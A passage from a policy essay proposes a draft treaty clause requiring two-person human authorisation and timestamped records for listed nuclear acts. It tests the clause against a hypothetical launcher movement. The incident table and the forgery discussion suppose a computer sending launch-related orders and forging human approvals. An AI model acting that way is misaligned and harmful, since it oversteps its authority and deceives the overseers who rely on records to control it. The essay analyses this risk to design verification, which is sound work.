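Even if all this research succeeds, it will leave out much of the conduct that worries governments. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, but a headquarters may need only a few chips to run an AI system that recommends targets. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit on computation or capability can hold indefinitely, and they see verification as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread.

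### A draft clause

For AI delegation itself, the most promising combination is a ban on a few named acts with records of who ordered them. The following draft is only an illustration:

1. Neither party shall launch a nuclear weapon, or carry out any other act listed in the Annex, unless two people have each decided to order it and have entered separate codes that no computer holds.
2. For every such act, the party shall record the rank of each person, the time at which each entered a code, and any computer recommendation they saw. Every ten minutes, it shall send the other party a digital fingerprint of its records, even if it has made no new ones.
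3. The Annex lists the departure of more than three mobile launchers for nuclear missiles from one base within an hour. It expires after two years unless the parties renew or replace it.
4. If either party asks about an act, a commission of both parties shall meet within five days. The party that carried out the act shall open its record to the commission. If it has no matching record, it has broken Article 1.

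The Annex adds an act that satellites can sometimes observe. In a crisis, crews move mobile launchers away from their bases to protect them from attack, but a rival may think the crews are preparing to fire. The number and the time limit give the parties a counting rule, so they would not have to agree on whether a movement was threatening.

Sending fingerprints at regular intervals keeps a party's messages from revealing that it has just moved its launchers. The expiry date makes the parties reconsider the list as technology changes. If they can't agree on a new list, the rule on launches still applies, because it is in the main text.

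### One incident under two texts

Suppose a satellite photographs 12 mobile launchers leaving a base at night. Intercepted radio messages suggest that the crews received their orders 20 seconds after a radar gave a false warning of an attack. The rival state suspects that a computer sent the orders.

A vague agreement might say that AI shall not be "autonomous for major military actions", a phrase that Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes from Bessent. The accused government could answer that moving launchers is a precaution, not a major action, and that the system was not autonomous because a general had switched it on. The accuser would disagree on both points. The two governments could argue through the incident channel, but it has no authority to settle the matter.

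Under the draft clause, the incident falls within the Annex because of the number of launchers. The commission meets, and the accused government must open the record for those ten minutes.

| What happened | Under the draft clause | Under the vague agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers decided and entered their codes | No breach, and the record supports the government's account | The accuser may still say that the officers only followed a machine |
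| A computer sent the orders, and there is no record of human approval | Breach, whatever the reason for the movement | Each side can defend its own reading |
| Two officers entered their codes within seconds because a screen told them to | No breach if they decided to do so, but a reason to revise the Annex | Each side can defend its own reading |
| A computer sent the orders and forged the approvals | Breach, but the record hides it | Each side can defend its own reading, if the accuser learns what happened |

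The draft clause works best when the accused government has an innocent explanation, because it can end the dispute by showing one record without revealing its whole command system. The clause also helps when the record is missing, because the accuser does not have to prove what a computer did.

Forgery remains the main weakness. The ten-minute deadline gives officials little time to invent a record after an incident, but a computer could create one in less than a second. The intercepted messages might then matter more than the record. The accuser could show the commission a specific contradiction if the messages showed that the orders went out before either code was entered, but it would have only a suspicion if the times matched.

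The clause also leaves out submarines, conventional weapons and the AI systems that advise leaders. An army could let a computer choose targets for a week without violating it, whereas the vague agreement would at least give a rival grounds to complain. Negotiators could keep a general promise of human control alongside the clause to cover such cases, but they should not expect the commission to enforce that promise.
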